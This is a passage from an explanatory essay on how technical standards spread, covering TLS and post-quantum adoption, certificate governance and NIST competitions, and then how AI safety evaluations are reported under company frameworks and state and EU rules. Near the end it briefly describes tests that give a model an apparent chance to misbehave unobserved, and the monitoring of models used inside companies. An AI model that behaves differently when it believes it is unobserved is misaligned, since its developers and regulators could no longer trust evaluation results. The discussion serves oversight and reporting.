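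The effect of antitrust pressure is harder to assess. The American government sued Microsoft in 1998, partly over its treatment of Netscape, and settled in 2001, just as Internet Explorer was nearing its peak. The settlement made it easier for computer makers to offer other browsers, but it did not require Microsoft to follow web standards or keep developing its browser. Google came under similar pressure only after Chrome had become the most used browser. The European Commission fined it in 2018, partly for making phone manufacturers install Chrome, and the American government sued over its search business in 2020. Cooperation on testing grew in the same years, and a company under investigation has good reason to be seen helping its competitors. But there is no direct evidence that this was Google's motive, and developers were asking for the same work.

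In 2024, an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The government asked the judge to make Google sell Chrome, but he refused in September 2025. The case also threatened Google's payments to other browsers for sending it searches. These payments provide most of Mozilla's income. The judge banned exclusive deals but allowed the payments to continue. Banning the payments entirely would have reduced Google's hold on search, but it might also have ended Mozilla's browser engine, the only major one that neither Google nor Apple owns.

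## Measuring the spread of cryptographic standards

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. When someone opens a page, the browser and the server first exchange a few messages, called the handshake. During the handshake, they agree on a secret encryption key, and the server proves its identity with a certificate, a file signed by a company that browsers trust. The browser's first message lists the versions of TLS and the kinds of key agreement it supports, and the server picks from the list.

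Because the handshake reveals these choices, researchers can track the spread of a new version. They can offer it to millions of servers and count how many accept, or record connections crossing a network and count how many use each version. TLS has monthly adoption figures, while the histories of Ethernet and graphics APIs give only rough dates.

The algorithms behind TLS are free to use, and so is most of the software, so consolidation among makers of cryptography matters little here. The relevant consolidation is among the browser makers, cloud hosts and content delivery networks that deploy TLS. A content delivery network uses its own servers around the world to answer visitors to other companies' websites. When a site uses Cloudflare, one of the largest of these networks, one encrypted connection runs from the visitor to Cloudflare and another runs from Cloudflare to the site's own machine,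 called the origin server. The measurements do not compare these markets before and after a shakeout, so they can only show how concentration affects a standard's spread.

### Netscape's protocol and Microsoft's

Netscape released the first widely used protocol for encrypting web traffic, Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), with its browser in 1995. Other engineers soon found weaknesses in it, and later that year Microsoft published a rival, Private Communications Technology (PCT), which corrected some of them. Netscape replied in 1996 with a redesigned version, SSL 3.0. The IETF then took over the work and in January 1999 published TLS 1.0, which was SSL 3.0 with small changes and a new name. Tim Dierks, who edited the specification, later recalled that the changes were made partly so that the IETF wouldn't appear to be simply approving Netscape's protocol.

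Netscape and Microsoft agreed on encryption in the same years that they shipped incompatible features for web pages. A page might look broken in a browser that didn't support its features, but a browser and a server without a common protocol could not make a secure connection, so online shops would have had to support both protocols. Netscape also lacked the veto that the larger firm has in Chen and colleagues' model. Although it had more users, it had published SSL, and Microsoft built SSL into Internet Explorer alongside PCT. Even though there were only two main rivals, the common standard arrived more than three years after Microsoft's proposal.

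### TLS 1.3 in three kinds of data

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, more than four years after the first draft. It drops older, weaker algorithms and usually saves one round trip between browser and server, so pages start to load sooner. Holz, Hiller and colleagues (2020), in *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web*, followed it from the drafts to the end of 2019 with three kinds of data:

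- scans of up to 277 million domains, which show what servers support
- records of more than 400 billion connections since 2012, from research networks in North America, which show what people use
- 11.8 million connections from 56,221 Android apps, which volunteers shared through a privacy tool

Each source has limitations. A scan counts an abandoned website and a busy one equally. The network records come from universities and similar institutions, whose users may not be typical. The Android data exclude browsers to protect the volunteers' privacy.

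By November 2019, 15 months after its publication, TLS 1.3 accounted for 19.5% of the connections that Holz and colleagues observed. About 31% of the million most popular sites supported it, but only 9% of all .com, .net and .org domains did. The previous version, TLS 1.2, had spread far more slowly, since the IETF published it in 2008 but it hardly appeared in the network records before mid-2013.

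The delay to TLS 1.2 shows that a standard can spread slowly even when there are few browser makers. Chrome supported it only from August 2013 and Firefox from April 2014. Holz and colleagues attribute much of its later growth to published attacks on older encryption. In a later summary, APNIC's *TLS 1.3* (2022), Holz mostly credits Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about government surveillance and describes the effect of some earlier attacks as almost negligible. Under either explanation, the few companies that could change the web's encryption quickly waited years for a reason to do so.

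For TLS 1.3, Holz and colleagues name centralisation as the main cause of the fast start. They compared large providers in May 2019:

| Provider | Share of popular sites with any TLS | Share of popular sites with TLS 1.3 | Share of all TLS connections | Share of TLS 1.3 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 13.5% | 59.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| Google | 5.7% | 11.3% | 22.0% | 50.0% |
| Facebook | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.0% | 26.8% |
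| Amazon | 7.5% | 0.8% | 28.6% | 0.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 1.3% | 0.1% | 8.6% | under 0.1% |

About 21% of popular sites supported TLS 1.3 that month. Excluding Cloudflare's sites, the figure was about 10%. But most of Cloudflare's sites received little traffic, and Google and Facebook accounted for over three-quarters of the connections that used TLS 1.3. A study would therefore have credited Cloudflare with most of the change if it relied only on scans, but with very little if it relied only on traffic.

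Amazon and Microsoft together received more than a third of all the encrypted connections in the records, but by November 2019 only about 4% of the popular sites on Amazon's machines and fewer than 2% of those on Microsoft's Azure supported TLS 1.3. This may be partly because both companies rent out machines on which customers install and configure their own software. Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace run the web server software themselves, so they can change it for every customer. None of Squarespace's sites supported TLS 1.3 before February 2019, but nearly 90% did by March. Control over the software seems to matter more than a host's size, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because GoDaddy, which hosted 15% of encrypted .com, .net and .org domains, did not enable TLS 1.3.

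National domains allow a rough comparison of concentrated and dispersed hosting markets. In Sweden, support for TLS 1.3 rose from 4.5% of encrypted domains in May 2019 to 38.6% in August. One company, one.com, hosted about a third of all Swedish domains and 86% of those with TLS 1.3. In France and Japan, where hosting ownership was more dispersed, support stayed below 5%. Across 54 national domains, support tended to be higher where a larger share of sites used Cloudflare; the correlation was 0.56 after Holz and colleagues removed six outliers. They examined hosting in particular countries after seeing which had unusually high or low support, so these cases illustrate the link between concentration and adoption better than they test it.

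### Trials before agreement

Large companies also affected the text of TLS 1.3. When Google tested early drafts, some servers and network equipment dropped any connection that used a new version number. The designers therefore made the opening messages look like TLS 1.2 and put the real version number in a separate field. A committee without access to so much traffic might have found the problem only after publication.

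Facebook controlled both its apps and its servers, so it could test each draft of TLS 1.3 under a private version number without affecting browser users. It reported that more than half of its internet traffic already used TLS 1.3 when the IETF published the standard. Google had the same control over both apps and servers with QUIC.

Companies that controlled only one side of a connection had to wait for the other. Cloudflare switched on a draft of TLS 1.3 for many customers in September 2016. Holz, Amann and colleagues (2019) report in *The Era of TLS 1.3* that only 0.06% of Cloudflare's connections used the protocol in December 2017. The figure reached 5–6% by May 2018, as browsers began to support newer drafts.

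Some of TLS 1.3's success probably had nothing to do with concentration. It made sites faster, and a server could add it while still accepting older versions, so early adopters did not lose visitors. IPv6 offered most networks no such immediate benefit. According to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*, which uses Cloudflare's data, TLS 1.3 and QUIC together carried 94% of web traffic that quarter, while IPv6 carried 30% of requests. Cautious organisations were also slower to adopt TLS 1.3. A year after its publication, about 5% of popular government sites supported it, compared with 45% of adult sites, according to Holz's summary.

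### The move to post-quantum encryption

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the key agreement method that most of the web has relied on. No such machine exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Post-quantum algorithms rest on mathematical problems that experts expect to be too hard even for quantum computers. Most of the web is moving to a hybrid key agreement method, which combines an older algorithm with a post-quantum one called ML-KEM so that an attacker would have to break both.

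Cloudflare enabled post-quantum key agreement for every site on its network in 2022, but a connection can use it only if the browser also supports it. Google enabled it by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024. Cloudflare's *Bringing more transparency to post-quantum usage, encrypted messaging, and routing security* (2026) reports that the share of human (non-automated) traffic using it rose from under 3% at the start of 2024 to over 60% in February 2026. The share had reached 73% by December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026).

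Apple contributed to this rise by adding post-quantum key agreement to its iPhone software in September 2025. Belson reports in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* that, among requests from Apple's mobile devices, the share supporting it rose from just under 2% to 11% in four days and passed 25% by early December. Hundreds of millions of people own these devices, but one company writes the software and turns on the new algorithm when owners update.

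Connections from Cloudflare to origin servers have changed more slowly. Thousands of companies and individuals run these servers, and each has to update its software or rely on a hosting company to do so. The share of origin servers that support post-quantum key agreement rose from 0.5% in 2023 to 12.8% in September 2026, according to *Automatic Key Exchange* (Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, 2026).

| Date | Human traffic to Cloudflare that uses post-quantum encryption | Origin servers that support it |
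|---|---|---|
| 2023 to early 2024 | Under 3% | 0.5% |
| Start of 2025 | 29% | Under 1% |
| February 2026 | Over 60% | About 10% |
| September 2026 | – | 12.8% |
| December 2026 | 73% | – |

The difference is consistent with the idea that a standard spreads faster when a few companies can enable it for everyone. Both connections use the same algorithm and have the same delivery network at one end. At the other end, a few browser and device makers control most of the visitors' software, while many different operators control the origin servers. But the two columns measure different things, and the groups differ in more than concentration.

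The first column counts traffic and the second counts machines. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that a server with a million visitors a day and one with ten each count once in the second chart. If the 12.8% of servers with support were the busiest, they could handle half the traffic. The origin figure also measures support, while the visitor figure measures use. Some servers may support the new algorithm but still use the old one, in which case the true gap in use would be wider.

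OpenSSL, the software that many servers use for encryption, included post-quantum key agreement by default only in 2025, a year after Chrome. The post-quantum share of human traffic passed 12.8% at some point in 2024, so origin servers seem to be about two years behind. Server owners may eventually catch up as they replace old systems, but they tend to update less often than browsers, which usually install new versions automatically. They also have reason to be careful, because about 0.34% of origin servers in an earlier Cloudflare test failed to connect when the new kind of key came first.

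Comparing automated programs (bots) with human users avoids the problem of units. TechnologyChecker reports that 57.3% of all requests to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption in the third quarter of 2026, and that bots made 35.5% of requests. Cloudflare's figures for human traffic were about two-thirds in April and 73% in December. If the human share in the third quarter was between those figures, the bot share would have been about 29–40%. Many programmers write the software that bots run on, and they choose their own tools and updates. But a few large companies operate the busiest bots, so bots are only a partial example of a scattered group.

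Until 2026, Cloudflare opened each connection to an origin server with the old kind of key, and the server had to request the post-quantum one. Cloudflare now tests every server daily and starts with the best method that the server accepts. Ahmad and colleagues report that post-quantum connections to the servers tested so far rose from about 25 billion to 45 billion a day, and that much of the increase came from this change. About a third of the first million or so domains now prefer the post-quantum method. So a large intermediary can get servers to use a method they already support without asking each owner, but it cannot add support to a server with old software.

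Published figures from outside Cloudflare fall between those for the two groups. Slides on westerbaan.name cite a survey by Jan Schaumann, who found that 41% of the million most popular sites supported post-quantum key agreement in February 2026, up from 28% in March 2025. Many of these sites use a content delivery network, so the survey combines sites whose encryption is managed by a few large companies with sites managed separately.

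Government pressure probably helped too. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466* mentions an American executive order that sets a 2030 deadline for migration. Most human traffic had already switched by October 2025, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), and the order came later, so it cannot explain the early rise. Companies may have been responding to earlier official plans. The order also does not explain why visitors' connections changed before origin connections.

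### Who sets the rules for certificates

Post-quantum key agreement does not protect certificates, nearly all of which still use older signatures. An attacker with a quantum computer could forge a certificate and pretend to be a bank. Replacing certificates is harder than upgrading key agreement because certificate authorities, the companies that issue them, have to change along with browsers and servers. Cloudflare (2026) also points out that adding the new signatures is not enough, because an attacker can still use a forged certificate with an old signature on any browser that accepts one.

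Browser makers have the most power over this process. They write the rules jointly with certificate authorities in the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker decides which authorities its own browser trusts. In 2019, the forum voted on whether to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but about two-thirds of the voting certificate authorities opposed it, so it failed. A few months later, Apple announced that from September 2020 Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Authorities could not sell certificates that failed on every iPhone, so they complied, and other browser makers adopted the same limit. When Apple proposed a gradual cut to 47 days in 2025, nobody voted against it.

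Apple's action quickly produced a uniform rule after the normal process had failed to. As at the W3C, the other members had less power than the formal vote suggested. Google had used the same power in 2017, when it announced that Chrome would gradually stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest authorities, because Symantec had made errors in issuing them. Symantec sold its certificate business that year. These decisions probably made the web safer, but the companies that had to follow them could neither block them nor appeal.

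Because sites want their certificates to work in every major browser, one browser maker can impose a stricter rule on everyone but cannot introduce a new kind of certificate alone. The IETF is developing a format called Merkle Tree Certificates, which keeps post-quantum certificates small by moving much of the signature data into a shared public log. Browsers can download signed summaries of the log in advance and use them for many sites. GeekRadar reports that Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue these certificates by the end of March 2027 and has completed a trial with Chrome, but needs Google's approval before Chrome will trust them. The few other major browser makers would have to accept them too.

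### Choosing algorithms by competition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), not the browser makers, chose the post-quantum algorithms through an open competition, a format it has used since the 1990s. Researchers from any country submit designs and spend several years trying to break one another's. NIST drops the weak designs and chooses from the rest.

NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which protects the data in most TLS connections, through a competition. It began considering 15 designs in 1998 and in 2000 picked one by two Belgian researchers. For post-quantum algorithms, it accepted 69 designs into the first round in 2017, named four winners in 2022 and published the first three standards in 2024. Both competitions had far more participants than the contest between SSL and PCT, which involved two companies, but NIST still reached a decision each time.

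A committee of 69 rival sponsors would probably have deadlocked if it had needed consensus. NIST could settle the matter because it had the authority to choose and no product of its own to favour, like the neutral participant in Farrell and Simcoe's model. Many of the designers were also academics, who had their reputations at stake but few customers to lose. The large number of teams even helped, since each had a reason to look for faults in the others' work.

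Government agencies are not always neutral, so their standards need outside scrutiny. A public contest makes a deliberate weakness harder to hide. In 2006, NIST approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG without an open competition. Cryptographers soon warned that whoever picked its constants could have built in a way to predict its output. After the Snowden disclosures strengthened suspicions that the National Security Agency had done so, NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

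Large companies still influenced standards by deploying designs early. Google and Cloudflare tested post-quantum key agreement on live traffic in 2019, five years before the standard was published. One of the designs they tested, SIKE, remained under consideration until researchers broke it in 2022 with an ordinary computer. Red Sift's *post quantum key establishment ten years later* observes that this strengthened the case for hybrids, which combine a post-quantum design with a conventional one. The 2019 trial had used a hybrid, so its traffic would have stayed private.

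### When everyone shares a flaw

If every browser and server relies on the same algorithm, a flaw discovered in it can affect them all. Suppose each of four algorithms has an independent 5% chance of failing. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 5% chance that all traffic becomes readable. If a quarter of users choose each, the expected loss is still 5% of traffic, but the chance that some traffic is exposed rises to about 19%, while the chance that all of it is exposed becomes negligible. If everyone uses a hybrid of two algorithms, the chance of exposure is only 0.25%, because both must fail, but the hybrid requires more computation and larger messages.

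Experts are more likely to find a fault in an algorithm that everybody uses than in one of twenty obscure ones, but attackers also have more to gain from finding it. The effect of a fault also depends on whether it is in the standard or in a particular product. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 was a programming error in OpenSSL that exposed about 17% of the web's secure servers. Servers that used other software for the same standard were safe from it. If a fault is in the mathematics of the standard, switching to another company's product that uses the same standard does not help.

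HAWK, a proposed algorithm for digital signatures, had such a fault. It had survived two years of expert review as a candidate in another NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. For a 128-bit key, this would reduce the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a large organisation. An AI model working with one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the attack was published, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

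The withdrawal caused little disruption because nobody had deployed HAWK. NIST could continue with other candidates, and Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* recommends using ML-DSA, the signature standard NIST has already published, while the competition continues. This supports taking time to agree on a standard, even if large companies could spread one within months. However, human experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the weakness, so a long review does not guarantee that flaws will be found.

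Flaws in cryptography that people already rely on are much harder to deal with. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were not affected. They told the American government first and are withholding their methods. They named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot yet judge how much of the web depends on the weak ones.

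A concentrated industry can respond to such news quickly. OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* records that eight companies backed the government's call for a faster move to NIST's standards on 2 December. They included Amazon, Cloudflare and the browser makers Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare (2026) moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027. The companies could act together because a common replacement already existed, but they cannot update the many origin servers that other people run.

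The replacement could also become a common point of failure. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In late 2026, Anthropic published new mathematics on these problems. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) concluded that the resulting attacks would need quantum computers that do not exist and would take longer than the life of the galaxy. NIST had already prepared for a more serious result. One of its 2024 signature standards does not use lattices, and in 2025 it selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

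## How AI safety evaluations are reported now

Researchers can track the spread of a new version of TLS month by month, but they have no equivalent measure for standards in AI safety evaluations. Developers publish most of their results in model reports (also called system cards or model cards) that accompany a new model. Each developer decides what to include, and researchers have to compare the reports item by item to see how far they follow a common standard.

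Developers could share a standard for the test, the software that runs it, the table of results, the written report, or the threshold at which a result triggers action. They can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. For example, two companies can run the same software on different questions, or get the same score and respond differently.

Two of the leading candidates for a shared reporting standard are recent proposals by researchers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for results, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for written reports on chemical and biological tests.

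| Layer | What developers would share | Leading candidate | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Tasks and grading rules | None overall; in virology, the Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio, a non-profit |
| Software and log format | The program that runs a test and records the answers | Inspect | UK AI Security Institute |
| Table of results | Fixed fields for scores and settings | Every Eval Ever | A coalition of researchers |
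| Written report | A list of what to explain to readers | STREAM | Its authors, mostly at research non-profits |
| Threshold | The result that requires a response | None | Each developer sets its own |

### Software and tables of results

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, released Inspect as free, open-source software in 2024. An evaluator supplies a set of tasks, a method for attempting them and a scorer that grades the answers. Inspect then runs the test and saves a log of what the model did. Anyone can copy or modify the code, so companies that use Inspect depend less on the Institute than game developers depend on Microsoft for Direct3D.

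HELM, from Stanford University, and lm-eval-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, do similar work, but the three programs save results in incompatible formats. The choice of program can also change the score. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, a Meta model, for which evaluators reported both 63.7% and 48.8% on the same general-knowledge test because of differences in the software.

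Every Eval Ever converts the output of these programs without replacing them, much as gateways linked networks that used different protocols. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* dates the project to February 2026. Each record lists who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores, and can include the model's individual answers. By May 2026, the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 tests, from results in 31 formats.

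The format also records how to read a score. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. Two common programs start from the same total error, but one averages it over tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and the other over whole words. Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second. A reader who saw both scores labeled only "perplexity" would think the model had done much worse in one of two identical runs.

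Batzner and colleagues required few fields so that they could include older results, which left many records incomplete. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of records listed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, and 27% listed the service the evaluator used to run the model.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information was missing from about 100,000 results in Every Eval Ever. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had reported 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

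Results usually could not be compared, because 98.2% of model-test pairs had a result from only one party. When several organisations reported the same metric, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases. Most of these tests measure general ability, not danger, and a developer may have published a setting that contributors did not copy into the collection. The figures therefore describe the public record better than what developers know or disclose elsewhere.

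At least one project outside AI research, the one behind the free website-building software Drupal, has chosen the format for its AI test results and keeps its test cases compatible with Inspect. Wider use depends on the developers, who hold most of the missing settings. The format also only partly supports tests that involve human judgments or several AI agents working together, which limits its use for some safety evaluations.

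### What STREAM covers

STREAM's eight authors include researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), SecureBio, Stanford University and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological weapons risks. It has 28 items in six groups:

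- **Relevance:** which threat the test concerns, what result would confirm or rule out a dangerous ability, and an example question with an answer.
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, what kind, and who or what grades the answers.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to get the model's best performance.
- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
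- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the test, or why a human comparison would not work.
- **Interpretation:** what the developer concludes, what evidence would overturn that conclusion, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

The item on safeguards shows why such details matter. A model that refuses to answer questions about viruses will score badly on a virology test even if it is capable of answering them correctly. If someone later gets around the refusals, the low score will have made the model seem safer than it was.

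Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. A developer could then meet the standard without publishing everything. STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could satisfy every item by fully describing a poor test.

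In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti scored three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each item separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They also sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

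The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. In the overall count, 16 of the 23 items were partly or fully met by at least one of the three reports. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or specific conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

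All three scorers had helped write STREAM, so they were measuring the companies against their own proposal. Because the reports came out before STREAM did, the scores show how far existing practice was from the checklist, but not whether developers have followed it since. Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed, and some other companies had published too little to score.

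### One virology test in three reports

All three reports included a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model must find faults in laboratory procedures. The companies have since released newer models, so the comparison illustrates the problem and doesn't describe their current reporting.

| Field | OpenAI, o3 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
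| Task | Pick the one correct answer | Pick the one correct answer | Pick every correct answer |
| Questions | Early version | Early version | Apparently the final version |
| Human experts' score | Yes | No | Yes |
| Labelled margins of error | No | Yes | No |
| Example question | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No |

The o3 and Gemini results are the most comparable, because both companies used the early questions and asked for a single answer. But readers could not tell whether a gap of a few points between them was due to chance, because OpenAI gave no labelled margin of error. Such a gap could also reflect how hard each company tried to get good answers from its model.

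Neither score is comparable with Opus 4's. On a question with five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time if there is a single correct answer, but only about 3% of the time if it must match the full set of correct answers, because there are 31 possible sets.

OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the single-answer version of a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, which requires them to select every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. Reed and colleagues think OpenAI should have explained how its choice of version might affect the result, though SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when the o3 report came out.

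The human scores have a similar problem. The experts had to choose every correct answer, so comparing their scores with a model's single-answer score makes the model look better than it is. Omitting expert scores can also mislead. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's results on six chemical and biological tests, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three and possibly level with them on the other three.

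A common table of results would fix much of this, since it could record the test version, answer format and margin of error in the same place for every model. But it would not make the companies put the same effort into elicitation. Equal effort requires one evaluator to test all the models in the same way, as SecureBio did with o1 and o3.

### Thresholds in company frameworks

Even when two scores are comparable, readers need to know what each company would do about them. Companies describe their plans in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Twelve companies published a framework after committing to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six others had made the same commitment but had not published one when the non-profit SaferAI assessed the frameworks.

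In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve for SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis (which includes setting thresholds), risk treatment, and governance (who decides and who checks). The table gives the overall scores and the scores for two of the four areas.

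| Company | Overall | Risk analysis | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
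| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best practice on every criterion | 51% | 28% | 75% |

The last row shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing framework on each criterion. In governance, a typical company would rise from 20% to 75%, so companies could build a shared standard largely from rules that at least one of them has already adopted. In risk analysis, the typical company would reach only 28%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Companies trying to agree on thresholds today would have little good practice to draw on.

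Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for firm promises, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a promise that vague. They also found that several companies judge their own risk relative to what competitors have released. If one company lowers its standards, the others may lower theirs without breaking any commitment.

The scores measure what companies promise in one document, not what they do. A careful company that writes little would score badly. Companies can also break their promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model report after promising in its framework to share evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, ahead of much larger firms. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

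Other organisations have tried to supply common wording. METR (2025) published an example framework based on Californian law and the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI. A METR template also includes suggested descriptions of unacceptable risk, such as a model that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Developers may rewrite these descriptions as they like, so two companies using the template could set different thresholds.

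### What the law requires in a report

Three sets of rules require the largest developers to report on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Regulators could begin enforcing the parts of the Act that the code covers on 2 August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

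| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main report on a new model | Public summary of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | The same | Report to the EU's AI Office, with a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risk |
| Models in use inside the company | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The same, but the state must agree to a different schedule | Description of how the company uses the model, including to develop other models |
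| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by the AI Act |

Both states also require developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The two state laws share much of their text. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), their definitions of catastrophic risk are identical. Both cover the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, and that involves the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon. The states therefore share a threshold for harm, but each developer decides which test result would indicate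 that its model could reach it.

Small differences in wording could still matter. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a framework that describes how a developer "approaches" ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists nearly the same subjects, but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. New York also authorized a new state office to make further rules, so its requirements may become more specific.

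Neither state specifies which details developers must report about evaluation results. A developer has to summarise its assessments but can choose which scores, margins of error and human comparisons to include. Either two paragraphs or a report that satisfies every STREAM item might count as a summary. However, California encourages disclosures that match the industry's best practices, and both states require a developer's framework to cover how it incorporates industry standards. If most developers adopted a checklist such as STREAM, a company that ignored it might have to explain why.

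Developers may also redact trade secrets and information that could endanger the public. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A regulator could check a redaction later, but readers cannot recover the missing details they would need to compare two companies that redacted the same field differently.

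Governments have gone further in standardising incident reports than evaluation reports. In November 2025, the European Commission published a template with set fields for serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). New York's law lists four items for an incident report, including the date and whether the incident involved a model in internal use. Evaluations need a longer form than incidents because an incident report describes one event, while the meaning of an evaluation result depends on the test, the settings and the effort behind it.

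### A template for three sets of rules

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has written a template for risk reports that is meant to satisfy all three sets of rules at once. It covers only models that a company uses internally, often for weeks or months before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the danger into a model misbehaving on its own and an employee misusing or stealing it. For each, the developer reports on means, motive and opportunity.

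Evidence about a model's means includes its scores on hard tests of hacking and AI research. Evidence about its motive includes tests that give it an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved. For opportunity, the developer describes what the model is permitted to do and who monitors it. The developer then has to argue from this evidence that using the model internally adds little risk beyond that of models already available to the public.

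Under a timetable that combines the different rules, a developer would update its report every three months, which matches the default schedule in both states, and also within 14 days if a more capable model or a serious incident undermined the earlier argument. Details of defences against employees would go to regulators in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help someone plan a theft.

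Some of the template's requirements would make reports easier to compare. Developers would have to explain why they had left out a type of evidence, so readers could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. They would also have to give the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and describe their test methods in a technical annex. For chemical and biological tests, Delaney and colleagues recommend that reports using the template follow the STREAM standard.

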